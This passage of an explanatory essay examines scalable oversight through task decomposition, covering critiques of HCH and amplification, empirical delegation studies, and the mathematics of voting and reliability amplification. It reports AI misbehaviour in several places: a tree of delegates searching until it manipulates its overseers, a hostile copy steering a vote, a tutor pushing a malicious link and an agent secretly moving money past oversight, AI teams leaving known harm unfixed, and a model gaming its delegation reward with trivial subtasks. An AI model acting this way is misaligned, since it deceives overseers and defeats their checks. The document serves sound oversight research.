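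The main objection is that universality depends on who the onlooker is, because the delegates in the tree must together know every fact the onlooker knows. A debate judged by Alice is universal from Bob's point of view only if Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows. This is a problem for schemes that give each delegate only small, safe inputs, because people can't use know-how that depends on seeing more. Christiano suggested judging such a tree from the viewpoint of an onlooker with the same gaps. A reader asked why anyone who knows more should trust that viewpoint. Christiano replied with the example of an AI system that people who knew little chemistry would expect to work out well. He thought this should reassure a chemist too, even though the system might cause a chemical disaster that the chemist would have foreseen. This reassurance is weak, because disasters that an expert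 could foresee are the ones an overseer should catch. Christiano called the issue subtle and expected to replace the definition before anyone relied on it.

### Rewriting a computation in human steps

Complexity theory gives a more general reason to expect that a suitable tree exists. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving appeal to the extended Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine, a very simple idealised computer, can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slow-down. (Quantum computers are a suspected exception, but current AI systems don't run on them.) Human judgement and AI systems' processing are both computations, so any AI computation can be rewritten as steps that humans can judge, and the rewritten version is at most polynomially longer. The argument doesn't apply to the function f, but only because f is defined so that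 nobody can compute it from anything simpler.

A human-judgeable form that is only polynomially longer than an AI system's own computation can still be far too long. If the system needs a million steps and the human-judgeable form needs the cube of that, or 10¹⁸, a machine writing out a billion steps per second would take more than 30 years to finish. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that such a gap could arise in practice because a language model may turn its vast training data into quick rules of thumb, while a justification that a person could follow might have to go back through the data. The protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit how many steps an honest debater needs, but these are steps of the human-judgeable form, so the limit is of little use when that form is enormous.

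One response is to expand only the part in dispute. Suppose the AI system's reasoning has 1,000 steps, and justifying each one takes 1,000 steps that a human can judge. Writing out everything takes a million steps. If Alice writes the short version first and Bob picks one step for her to expand, she writes only 2,000. This works as long as Bob can tell which step to pick, but sometimes he can't.

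The Church–Turing argument also doesn't guarantee that any of the human-judgeable steps would bear on whether the answer is good, and an overseer needs steps that do. A neural network produces its answer through a very long series of multiplications and additions. A clerk with a calculator could check each one and confirm that the network computed its answer correctly, but would have no idea whether the answer was true or whether acting on it was safe. Likewise, Ought's tree could run the network as one of its algorithms without anyone in the tree understanding what the network was doing.

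### Yudkowsky's challenges

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar point to Christiano in 2018. He borrowed John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for replying to messages in Chinese. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the man can't get it to order the food he likes, because he doesn't know which symbols are about food. In the same way, a million decent people who pass messages around a machine they don't understand can't make the machine decent. Letting them break the rules wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when to do it.

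Christiano answered that he doesn't assume a system made of benign parts is itself benign. He thinks systems go wrong when something inside them searches hard for the wrong thing. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no such search, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. This premise is more defensible, but it has to hold for every way of combining the delegates. Yudkowsky objected that a large enough tree of delegates could search by trial and error, keeping whatever answers the delegates approve of, and he expected such a search to discover how to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that this would leave them with the original problem.

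Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed more about whether the tree could be capable at all. Yudkowsky asked how people who start the day knowing arithmetic and reach algebra by evening could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without computing it in full. He chose this example because it has no everyday metaphor. A second derivative can be explained as acceleration, but he doubted that anyone without calculus could get far enough with a metaphor to design something with this method. He suspected that the tree would succeed only by running a powerful AI program that nobody in it understood. Christiano proposed finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and trying them. He expected that he could show trees doing things he considered even harder, but wasn't sure Yudkowsky would agree that they were.

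Yudkowsky also questioned whether repeating the process keeps producing better answers. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, improved by learning from the results of its own search, and the rules of Go always gave it an outside standard for who had won. If a network has no outside score but its moves get somewhat better the longer it runs, one could train a second network to jump straight to where the first would be after 100 steps and continue from there. This stops helping once the original network has nothing more to offer. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a serious limit because he believes that people, even those with little time each, eventually converge on good enough answers, but whether people with little time do so is disputed.

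The delegates in a real system would be models trained to imitate people. Yudkowsky saw the appeal of exact imitation, which would copy a person's good intentions along with their behaviour. But imitating someone may be harder than outperforming them. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator, for example, but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. He concluded that a model able to imitate people perfectly would already be dangerously capable, and that a less exact imitation might lose the good intentions. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He planned to rely instead on an amplified overseer, more capable than the model and able to inspect its workings, and on methods for finding situations in which the model would behave badly. He described these as hard problems that remain even if amplification works.

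### Who divides the problem?

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, focused his 2022 criticism on the person at the top of the tree. He called it a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered view was kinder. He mainly argued that good ways to divide a problem are scarce, since businesses would pay a fortune to people who could reliably find new ones.

Wentworth expects a business owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, even though people have had centuries and a strong financial incentive to work out how such a pair should cooperate. The owner knows what the contract should achieve but not how to write it, while the lawyer knows how to write it but not what it should achieve. An engineer who joined the discussion had found that the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the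 algorithm, or to notice that the customer needed something slightly different, which someone given only the laser would never have seen. In the engineer's experience, a team of ten who constantly explained things to each other could design a better device than any one member, but a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed.

Wentworth argues that some of this labour is impossible to delegate. A person who can't tell real experts from convincing fakes in some field probably can't tell who would be a good judge of them either. If the person asks the tree to choose the experts, they still have to decide whether to believe the tree's choice.

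Defenders replied that the person at the top could forward the question undivided to something like a scientific community of copies, with many teams trying different approaches and others criticising the results. Since a hypothetical tree has no resource limit, more than 99 per cent of its effort could go to checking. Another reply was that companies make iPhones and airliners, although nobody could design either alone.

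Wentworth accepts that some problems divide well, and cites assembly lines as proof. He worries that supervising powerful AI may involve many subproblems, and that the scheme fails if there is even one that people can't divide without losing something crucial. Companies also find out when a phone doesn't work, but the tree may have nothing to test its conclusions against. As for the scientific community, he objects that the person has to know to set it up, how to do so, and which questions to give it. If the scheme depends on these abilities, the plan should include them from the start so that others can assess them. Asking the tree for a list of the right questions doesn't help much, because a list that is missing a crucial question looks complete to anyone who hasn't thought of that question. This is a problem for Ought's hope of going meta, because although a bigger budget may well produce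 a better plan, the person at the top can't tell from the plan alone whether it is good enough.

Wentworth admits that the same argument applies to anyone thinking alone, who can't detect their own omissions either. But a scheme that only gave a person more time to think wouldn't add to the omissions they would have made anyway, while a tree may add new ones at every split.

### Copies with nothing to quarrel about

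The comparison with companies and bureaucracies may be unfair. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, pointed out that economists' theories of why organisations are inefficient nearly all assume that the members have different goals. Without this assumption, most of the inefficiency in the models disappears. The copies in a tree all have the same goals, with no careers or departments of their own to protect.

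Wentworth thinks this explains much less than it seems to. He argues that most people in real bureaucracies are decent and trying to help. He had worked at companies of about 20 people where hardly anyone schemed for credit, and coordination was still difficult. He thinks much of the difficulty is that people don't know what others know. Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating what was safe. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they estimated the risk and paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. This ended most of the negotiation, because each person could see from the price how much their outing would cost the others. Dai accepted the example but replied that a tree with unlimited free labour could devote a great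 deal of it to communication, and that selfish housemates would have made things worse by misreporting their risks.

Shared aims also don't stop bad ideas from spreading. In a large tree, the person at each level receives many answers from below and passes up the ones that seem important. A striking falsehood may get passed up at every level. An answer that reaches the top has been selected from a vast number of messages for being persuasive, even if nobody intended this. Identical copies might be even more vulnerable than a mixed group, since an argument that fools one of them is likely to fool the next.

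Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, saw an advantage in identical delegates. A company has to teach its procedures to each new employee, but the designers of a tree can work out an elaborate procedure once and every copy will know it. Wentworth found this convincing, but said that if the scheme depends on such procedures, the proposals should focus on them and researchers should be testing them on people, as Ought had begun to do with relays of programmers. Shah also argued that size could help. If each agent can ask two subquestions, then 100 rounds of amplification approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ members, or about 10³⁰, which might use strategies that no human organisation could. Wentworth answered that organisations usually get worse as they grow, so anyone who expects the trend to reverse at some enormous size should explain why.

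### A tree or one long life

People often describe HCH as if it were one person thinking for a very long time. Its defenders illustrate this with someone who wants to buy a house and is open to hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods that differ in things like safety, price and walkability. This person would visit every neighbourhood if they had enough time. They could also send a copy of themselves to check each feature of each neighbourhood, have other copies combine the reports into a judgement of the whole neighbourhood, and compare the neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. With 200 cities, 30 neighbourhoods in each and 20 features to check, this comes to 120,000 checks, which would take one person about 15 working years at 15 minutes each.

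The two procedures could still end with different houses. Someone who visits neighbourhoods for 15 years learns what they care about. In the third year they may notice that the places they liked were all quiet, though quiet wasn't on the list, and look again at the neighbourhoods they saw earlier. In the tree, each copy sees one feature and then stops. A copy higher up could notice the pattern in the reports and order a new round of checks, but only if the reports mention noise. The long-lived person can also use impressions they never put into words.

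Christiano thinks the tree can be thought of as a person thinking for a long time if all goes well, and that nobody knows whether it will. Shah sees the comparison mainly as an aid to intuition. He thinks safety requires something weaker, that a large team of copies of a non-expert can be as capable as an expert. This weaker requirement avoids having to say what a person would be like after 10,000 years of thought, which is also unclear. But it still faces the problem in the relativity textbook example, where the non-experts together have to do what an expert does after years of study.

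The time limit exists mostly because training needs many examples, and developers can collect many more examples of people thinking for ten minutes than for 1,000 days. Delegates only need enough time to do some work after reading the background. Yudkowsky believed that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, and much of his doubt concerned people who have only a day. Giving each delegate a month would address part of that doubt, but Christiano's scheme trains on what delegates do, and month-long tasks would yield too few examples.

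## How well people and models do a part without seeing the whole

Whether delegates can work on small parts of a task is partly an empirical question, which several groups have tested. For the overseer to reach a correct verdict, the *split* must produce parts that add up to the original question, and the *wording* of each subtask must give the delegate the right question and enough information to answer it. The delegate's *answer* must be correct, and the *aggregation* must combine the answers properly. The oracle assumption covers only the delegate's answer, so a delegate can satisfy it completely and the verdict will still be wrong if the overseer asked for the wrong thing.

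### Passing on unfinished work

Ought's relay programming tested whether a series of programmers, each working for ten minutes before handing over to someone new, could solve a mathematical puzzle that would take one person hours. One puzzle proposed for the game asks for the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of its digits are cubes. The person who proposed it expected to make almost no progress in ten minutes but thought they would probably solve it in five hours, the equivalent of thirty turns.

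One participant later recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes. The participant got furthest when the notes named a next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which they could do without understanding the rest of the puzzle. This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that how much a programmer could do in ten minutes depended largely on how the previous player had written the notes.

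In 2021 OpenAI applied the idea to books by training a model to summarise short passages, then summarise the summaries, until one summary of the whole book remained. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, count this as an early success on a realistic task. Summarising suits this approach because most passages make sense alone. The risk is losing a detail that matters only later, such as a remark in chapter three that identifies the murderer in chapter thirty. A delegate who summarises chapter three has no reason to keep the remark, and whoever combines the summaries cannot restore it. A more skilled reader would drop it too, unless the subtask included a hint about the rest of the plot.

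### Judging one step of an argument

Ought (2020) ran a more controlled experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, with Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that might undermine any of these steps. Judges who had not read the review saw one step each and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

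The analysis covers 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgements, with at least four judges for each step. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full trees, the best settings classified 34 of the 49 claims (69 per cent) correctly. They accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

Ought chose these settings after seeing the results, which makes the accuracy they gave less impressive. A step failed if roughly the lowest of its judges' estimates was below 23 per cent, so one sceptical judge could cause a whole claim to be rejected. When the rule instead required the median judge to be at least 75 per cent confident, accuracy fell to 55 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for calling every claim false. Simpler trees, with quotations directly under the main claim, reached 65 per cent, so the experiment doesn't show that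 the extra level of splitting helped. The judges also disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended heavily on the rule for combining their estimates.

Ought then studied the errors under a more moderate rule, which accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and the review mentions that one is a college graduate, but such clues were scattered through the text and hard to fit into a short quotation. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full review, many of the trees had this pattern:

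P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A judge who sees only q and answers "probably true" has answered correctly. A cleverer judge would say the same, because neither would have seen the evidence against the claim. This is a failure of wording, if wording includes the material supplied with the question.

In another case, the judges missed a gap in the argument that a careful judge could have noticed. The claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach a global audience although China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that the politics were the reason for the excitement. In fact, the reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert knew about the gap but couldn't point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and the review contained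 no sentence stating that the evidence was missing. Overlooked gaps of this kind contributed to eight of the nine false acceptances.

The split also caused some wrong rejections. One review praised a film by describing its heroine's miserable week, in which she meets a racist at the nursing home where she works and a stranger in a bar spoils the plot of her novel. The paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable, but no single sentence says the film is good. Indirect evidence like this contributed to six of the twelve wrong rejections. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight, and no judge of a single step could have corrected those mistakes.

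### Questions that vanish in the split

In the 2026 experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, divided each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. Subtasks with a confidence rating below 0.8 went to people recruited online, and the model then combined all the answers. These people could see the complete list of subtasks, so they had more context than Ought's judges. The researchers tested this method on the 191 questions where the model was least confident and reported accuracy for 122 of them.

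Three of the question sets were about whether an AI system was deceiving someone. The procedure got every one of these questions wrong, although people working without help had done much better on two of the sets and slightly better on the third. The sample included no more than ten questions from each set, but the subtasks make clear why the procedure failed. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, ground cover and how to keep cats away. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. None of the subtasks was to check whether the AI system was behaving suspiciously.

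Someone could answer all ten gardening questions perfectly and learn nothing about the link. More human involvement would not have helped much, because people would have received more gardening questions. Xu and colleagues suggest explicitly telling the model to produce subtasks about the AI system's conduct. This might work when the overseer already knows that deception is the issue, but an overseer who expects an ordinary gardening conversation would have no reason to add the instruction.

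Splitting a task can also lose something everyone knew from the start. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose which goal to give up.

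Either one agent built the whole program, or a manager divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a different coder. All the agents in a team were copies of the same model. There were five Anthropic models, and about 30 runs for each combination of model and team design. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about one point and five points for the other two models.

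The coders shared a workspace and could have run the finished program on real patient records, but they did so less often than single agents and so discovered fewer missed cases. When they did discover them, they were less likely than single agents to attempt a repair, and some noted the problem and left it to another agent. Splitting the work into modules had left no coder responsible for whether the modules together would let patients die.

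Srinivasan and colleagues estimated how much this explains. Across all five models, single agents caught cases at a rate 24 percentage points higher than teams. After controlling for whether anyone in a run had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about four points, so these behaviours account for 84 per cent of it. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so the figure doesn't prove that they caused the gap. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the gap, and that figure was not statistically significant.

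The remedies provide better causal evidence because the researchers did assign them at random. The most reliable remedy combined a safety document written by the manager with a "safety lead", a coder responsible for the whole program's safety who could change any file. In effect, this adds the missing subtask. Having agents review each other's modules did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to think about safety.

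Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had earlier found the same kind of loss in consulting work. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they had teams of agents write business proposals for ten scenarios based on real enforcement cases, such as a bank that wants higher profits from lending. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, but those who only had to search the web or project revenue did their part without considering ethics. Constraints that nobody had written into a subtask tended to disappear. Some agents who objected were ignored and then dropped from the others' emails, which is a failure of aggregation because their objections never reached the final proposal.

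Better models may not solve this. Shen and colleagues found that moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on the consulting and sepsis tasks but left it unchanged on the recommender. In the later study by Srinivasan and colleagues, Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on sepsis but the smallest on the recommender, at three points. An overseer can't predict what a team will do on one task from a model's behaviour alone or from a team's behaviour on another task.

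### Right answers to the wrong question

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested delegation on tasks that divide cleanly, where it seems most likely to work. The questions were little more than lists, such as a request for the release years of five books. The other tasks asked for the ages of Nobel laureates, the growth rates of countries and the launch years of products. In the single-agent condition, one model searched the web and answered everything. Under forced delegation, an orchestrating model that couldn't search sent each item to a copy of itself that could. The copy received only the orchestrator's request and returned only its final reply.

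The 32 comparisons covered four models from 2025, four kinds of fact, and facts from before and after the models' training data ended. Forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21, better in ten and equally well in one. Both methods averaged 77 per cent accuracy on older facts, but on recent facts the single agent scored 75 per cent and forced delegation 66.

Much of the trouble came from how the orchestrator worded its questions to the delegate. One user question asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, as orchestrator, had information only about a song with that title, so it prompted its delegate for the release year of the song by Lord Huron. The delegate correctly returned 2015, and the user got a wrong answer.

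The delegate in this example did nothing wrong. Even with perfect knowledge of every book and song ever released, it would have said 2015. So would an ideal oracle, because it can't see the question that the overseer should have asked. A better delegate therefore fixes only the errors in the delegate's own answers. A less competent delegate might even have been safer here, since a failed search for the song could have prompted GPT-5 to think again.

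The orchestrators added details to their requests because this usually helps. When GPT-5 told its delegate whether a title was a book, a film or a song, it was right 93 per cent of the time for older books, which its training data covered, but 6 per cent of the time for books published after that data ended. A rule against adding details would prevent these mistakes but also remove useful hints, such as one orchestrator's note that *Sebring* was by Kristen Ashley, which helped the delegate find the right book. The single agents sometimes made false assumptions too, but they were better placed to recover because they had direct access to the search results and to their own earlier assumptions.

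A delegate can sometimes correct a mistaken question using evidence it finds while trying to answer. An orchestrator asked about *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, as if it were a film. The novel appeared three times in the delegate's search results, but the delegate kept looking for a film and eventually guessed 1913. It could have replied that the title seemed to belong to a novel. This would require a delegate that can challenge the question and an overseer that is willing to consider the challenge. The delegate would also have to come across something that contradicts the request, which the judge who saw two quotations about rich kids and brats did not.

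### Wrong answers, and right answers that get lost

The most striking result in the study by Xu and colleagues comes from a sample of 12 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Splitting the questions and sending some subtasks to people produced one correct answer (8.3 per cent), against six (50 per cent) for people who answered the whole question unaided. The difference falls slightly short of conventional statistical significance.

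It also does not show that people do badly on small parts of science questions, because GPT-5-mini answered about 79 per cent of the GPQA subtasks itself. Several steps failed at once. Many of the questions required the solver to weigh several constraints together, such as a molecule's symmetry and its magnetic resonance spectrum, so they were split poorly into subtasks. The people were not scientists and did not know enough to answer some of the subtasks they received. On some questions the model was at least 90 per cent confident in every subtask, asked nobody, and was wrong. The aggregation step then combined these answers with no way to check them. The one success was an organic chemistry problem in which reagents are added one after another, so each reaction was a natural subtask.

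Results were better on other kinds of question. On questions that require looking up and combining several separate facts, accuracy rose from 45 to 55 per cent, and people handled almost half of the subtasks. On questions about long stories, it rose from 37.5 to 62.5 per cent, but the model sent people almost no subtasks. Xu and colleagues attribute that gain to the way the subtasks directed attention to the relevant passages. The gain is evidence that a good split helps, but it provides little evidence about human delegates.

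A correct or informative answer from a delegate may not reach the final verdict. In the web searches that Stojanovska and colleagues studied, sites often refused to let an agent open a page. A single agent saw the refusal and could try elsewhere, and it answered 73 per cent of the affected items correctly. Under forced delegation, accuracy on these items was 54 per cent. The delegate often didn't mention the refusal, so the orchestrator could unknowingly send another delegate to the same site. The researchers then told delegates to report pages they couldn't open. On recent growth rates, this raised GPT-5's accuracy from 35 to 44 per cent, still far below the single agent's 89, but lowered GPT-OSS's from 73 to 64 per cent.

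Orchestrators also rejected correct answers. One delegate correctly gave 2016 as the publication year of *A Gathering of Shadows*, but the orchestrator rejected the answer because it had the year as 2022. This happened to well under one per cent of correct answers. More often, an orchestrator received a correct answer and repeated the question, which wastes effort but need not cause an error. An overseer who accepted every answer would avoid both problems, but would also accept wrong answers such as 1913 for *The Calamity Club*.

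### Training a model to delegate to itself

None of the models in these experiments had received training for the particular form of delegation they were asked to use. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained models to launch copies of themselves, which could launch further copies, and to decide for themselves when to do so. The same model wrote the subtasks, answered them and combined the results, and training rewarded it at every level of the tree. An agent's reward was

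R = s + λ · (average success of the copies it launched),

where s measures success on the agent's own task and λ sets the size of a bonus for delegating well. In two of the three experiments λ was zero, because the model already delegated enough.

The first test was a crafting game in which making an item may require making several others first. The researchers trained two versions of a small model on medium-difficulty tasks, one with delegation and one without. On hard tasks, the version with delegation succeeded 88 per cent of the time and the version without it 20 per cent, even though the latter had enough memory for the entire task. On 50 questions that require a long chain of web searches, delegation raised the number of successes from 12 to 20. On questions about very long transcripts of *Dungeons & Dragons* games, it raised the average score from 0.203 to 0.320.

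Part of this improvement comes from doing more work. On the web questions that both versions solved, the delegating model took about 121 steps and the single agent about five. The delegating model was 18 times slower, because each search depended on the one before and the copies could rarely work in parallel. In the transcript experiment, the single agent had trained with a memory too short to read a whole transcript, and had learned to search for keywords instead. The crafting result is therefore the clearest evidence that training improved the delegation itself.

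The reward also assigns a failure to the agent that caused it. Suppose an agent asks its copy about the song when the user wanted the novel. The copy succeeds at its subtask and earns a full reward, while the agent that wrote the request fails at its own task and loses s. Over many examples, this rewards the model for asking better questions. When all the copies received only the reward for the overall result, success on medium-difficulty tasks was 79 per cent, compared with 89 per cent when each was also judged on its own subtask.

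The bonus has to be designed carefully, however. With λ = 0.4 and a bonus for the fraction of copies that succeed, an agent that solves its task and has three of its four copies succeed earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. Gandhi and colleagues also tried a bonus for the *number* of successful copies. Under that rule the same agent earns 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2, and every further copy that succeeds at something trivial adds another 0.4. The model learned to launch large numbers of copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks. The copies answered correctly, but splitting the task this way was useless, and after about 40 rounds of training the model's success rate collapsed.

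This training worked because the researchers could tell whether the final result was right. The crafting game has a definite goal, and the questions about searches and transcripts came with known answers. In scalable oversight, the overseer has no known answer to check against. Developers could train a model to delegate on checkable tasks and hope the skill carries over, but Gandhi and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of task and left transfer between tasks for future work. Most of their subtasks were also smaller versions of the original task, whereas an overseer who wants to know whether a gardening tutor is deceiving someone has to think of questions that differ in kind from the original one.

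## Random errors and how they add up

Even if an overseer splits a task well and words every subtask correctly, delegates who are nearly always right will occasionally make mistakes, such as misreading a number or typing "yes" for "no". If the mistakes are independent, meaning that one delegate's mistake makes another's no more likely, simple arithmetic gives their combined effect.

When the verdict requires every answer to be right, the answers' chances of being right multiply. If each of ten decisions goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, all ten go right with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 per cent, so the verdict fails 9.6 per cent of the time. A decomposition tree that splits five ways at each of four levels has 625 leaves. If delegates get only one leaf in a thousand wrong, all 625 answers are right only about 54 per cent of the time. The tree also has 156 questions above the leaves, and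 if combining the answers to each one fails one time in a thousand, the chance that everything is right drops to 46 per cent.

This is the worst case. In the caffeine review, one misread study among 99 would barely change the pooled estimate; this property is called stability. But very good delegates aren't reliable enough for a plan that needs many correct answers in a row.

### Asking three times

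The obvious remedy is to put each question to three delegates and take the majority answer. If each is wrong with probability ε, the majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong or all three are:

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

An error rate of one in a thousand becomes about three in a million. All 625 leaves of the tree are then correct 99.8 per cent of the time, but this takes three times as much work.

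This assumes that nobody miscounts the votes. A few lines of code can count yes-or-no answers perfectly, but if the answers are paragraphs, someone has to decide which of them agree, and that person or model can slip as well. Suppose the three answers are each wrong with probability η, and whoever reports the majority gets it wrong with probability ε. Write m = 3η² − 2η³ for the chance that the majority is wrong. The report is wrong if the majority was right and the reporter slipped, or if the majority was wrong and the reporter didn't:

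η′ = ε(1 − m) + (1 − ε)m = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Now let three such reports, each from separate delegates, go into another vote, and so on up the tree. The error rate stops changing when η′ = η. One solution is always η = ½, where the answers are no better than coin tosses. Dividing it out leaves a quadratic, whose lower root is

η = ½[1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))].

This is a real number only if ε is at most 1/6. The error rate settles near 0.059 at ε = 0.05, near 0.146 at ε = 0.1 and near 0.31 at ε = 0.15. Above 1/6, the error rate can only settle at ½, so adding more layers of voting makes the result worse.

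At ε = 0.05, then, voting leaves the final answer slightly less reliable than a single delegate's, but the error no longer grows with depth. Without voting, a yes-or-no answer passed through ten people in a row, each of whom flipped it 5 per cent of the time, would arrive wrong about 33 per cent of the time. Sun (2025) gives a related result in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*. A step with error rate ε passes on at most (1 − 2ε)² of the information it receives, which is 81 per cent for ε = 0.05 and leaves at most 12 per cent after ten steps.

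The idea of using majority votes to counter noise comes from the mathematician John von Neumann's lectures on machines with unreliable parts, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). He regarded error as "an essential part of the process" rather than an external accident. According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023), the hallmark of his construction is alternating between stages that compute and stages that correct errors.

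Hajek and Weller later established 1/6 as the exact limit for *formulas* whose parts take three inputs. A formula is a circuit in which each part passes its output to only one other, so it has the same shape as a decomposition tree. Evans and Schulman found the limit for any odd number of inputs. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) gives their expression, which comes to about 23 per cent for five inputs. For two inputs the limit is about 9 per cent. These theorems are encouraging for overseers, since most useful delegates are wrong less than one time in six, but they assume yes-or-no answers and independent errors.

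### Reliability amplification

Repeated amplification makes small error rates grow quickly. If an overseer consults ten copies of a model and one failure can spoil the result, a 1 per cent failure rate becomes nearly 10 per cent. Distillation then trains a new model on those results, and the overseer consults ten copies of the new model. After six rounds, the final answer depends in effect on a million copies of the original model. Even if each copy fails only one time in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent.

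*Reliability amplification*, a term Christiano introduced in 2016, is the task of turning a policy that usually works into one that works much more often. He assumed that a copy of the policy is benign except with probability ε, when it works against the overseer rather than just making a mistake. He suggested taking three copies, letting them talk, and having each propose an action. Each copy then approves any number of the three proposals, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most approvals.

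If two of the three copies are bad, they will probably win, but this happens only about 3ε² of the time. The more important case is a single bad copy, which happens about 3ε of the time. Picking a proposal at random would then choose the bad one a third of the time, giving a failure rate of about ε, the same as for a single copy. The scheme therefore helps only if the two benign copies can recognise each other's proposals as good more often than chance.

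A majority vote can correct random errors when a computer runs a calculation three times, because correct runs all give the same result. Three good researchers asked to plan the caffeine review would write three different plans, so no plan would have a majority. Christiano's extreme example has 99 good answers and one bad one. If each copy picks an answer at random, and copies with good answers can't recognise the other good answers, nothing brings the failure rate below 1 per cent.

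Tasks with several steps are harder still. Suppose the copies vote for the first step of one copy's plan, and only that copy knows the rest. If it later fails, the others can't take over, so the group is no longer protected against one copy's failure. Christiano concluded that the copies must work out a shared plan that any of them could continue.

Their abilities must also be roughly equal. In a discussion between two humans and a hostile superintelligence, the humans have two votes out of three, but the superintelligence is likely to get its way. Even if the humans reject its proposal, it can steer them towards whichever of the other two has a flaw they can't foresee. Discussion also takes time that the copies would otherwise spend on the question, so the gain in reliability comes with some loss of capability.

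Christiano gave a condition for making progress on both. Suppose a round of capability amplification adds Δ′ to capability and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while a round of reliability amplification subtracts Δ from capability and divides the failure rate by R. Some mixture of rounds improves both if

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

For example, suppose a capability round adds three units and multiplies failures by ten, while a reliability round loses one unit and divides failures by five. One capability round followed by two reliability rounds then gains one unit and cuts failures by 60 per cent. If a reliability round lost two and a half units instead, no mixture of rounds could gain units without increasing failures. If benign copies always recognise each other, the failure rate rises from ε to 10ε in the capability round and then becomes about 300ε² after the vote, so a single vote is enough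 to reduce failures overall whenever ε starts below one in 300. Christiano thought the general condition plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

He also noted that some training methods need less of this protection. If the overseer only scores a model's actions and fails 1 per cent of the time, the average score for an action shifts by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model trained on those scores should still learn to avoid terrible actions.

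### When the copies fail together

Voting removes only the errors that copies make independently. Suppose every copy gets the same 3 per cent of questions wrong and makes independent errors on 1 per cent of the rest. Each copy alone is wrong about 4 per cent of the time, so the formula for three independent votes predicts an error rate below 0.5 per cent. The actual rate is just over 3 per cent, and even a thousand copies couldn't bring it below 3 per cent. At that rate, the tree with 625 leaves would have about 19 wrong answers.

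Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states the limit for pools of different models. Let β be the share of questions on which every model in the pool is wrong. Any method that ends by choosing one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model, is right at most 1 − β of the time. With 15 models from nine providers, β was about 3 per cent on two sets of test questions. In a pool of 67 models, all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted only 2.3 per cent, although 17 is a small number and a few of the failures could be mistakes in the answer key.

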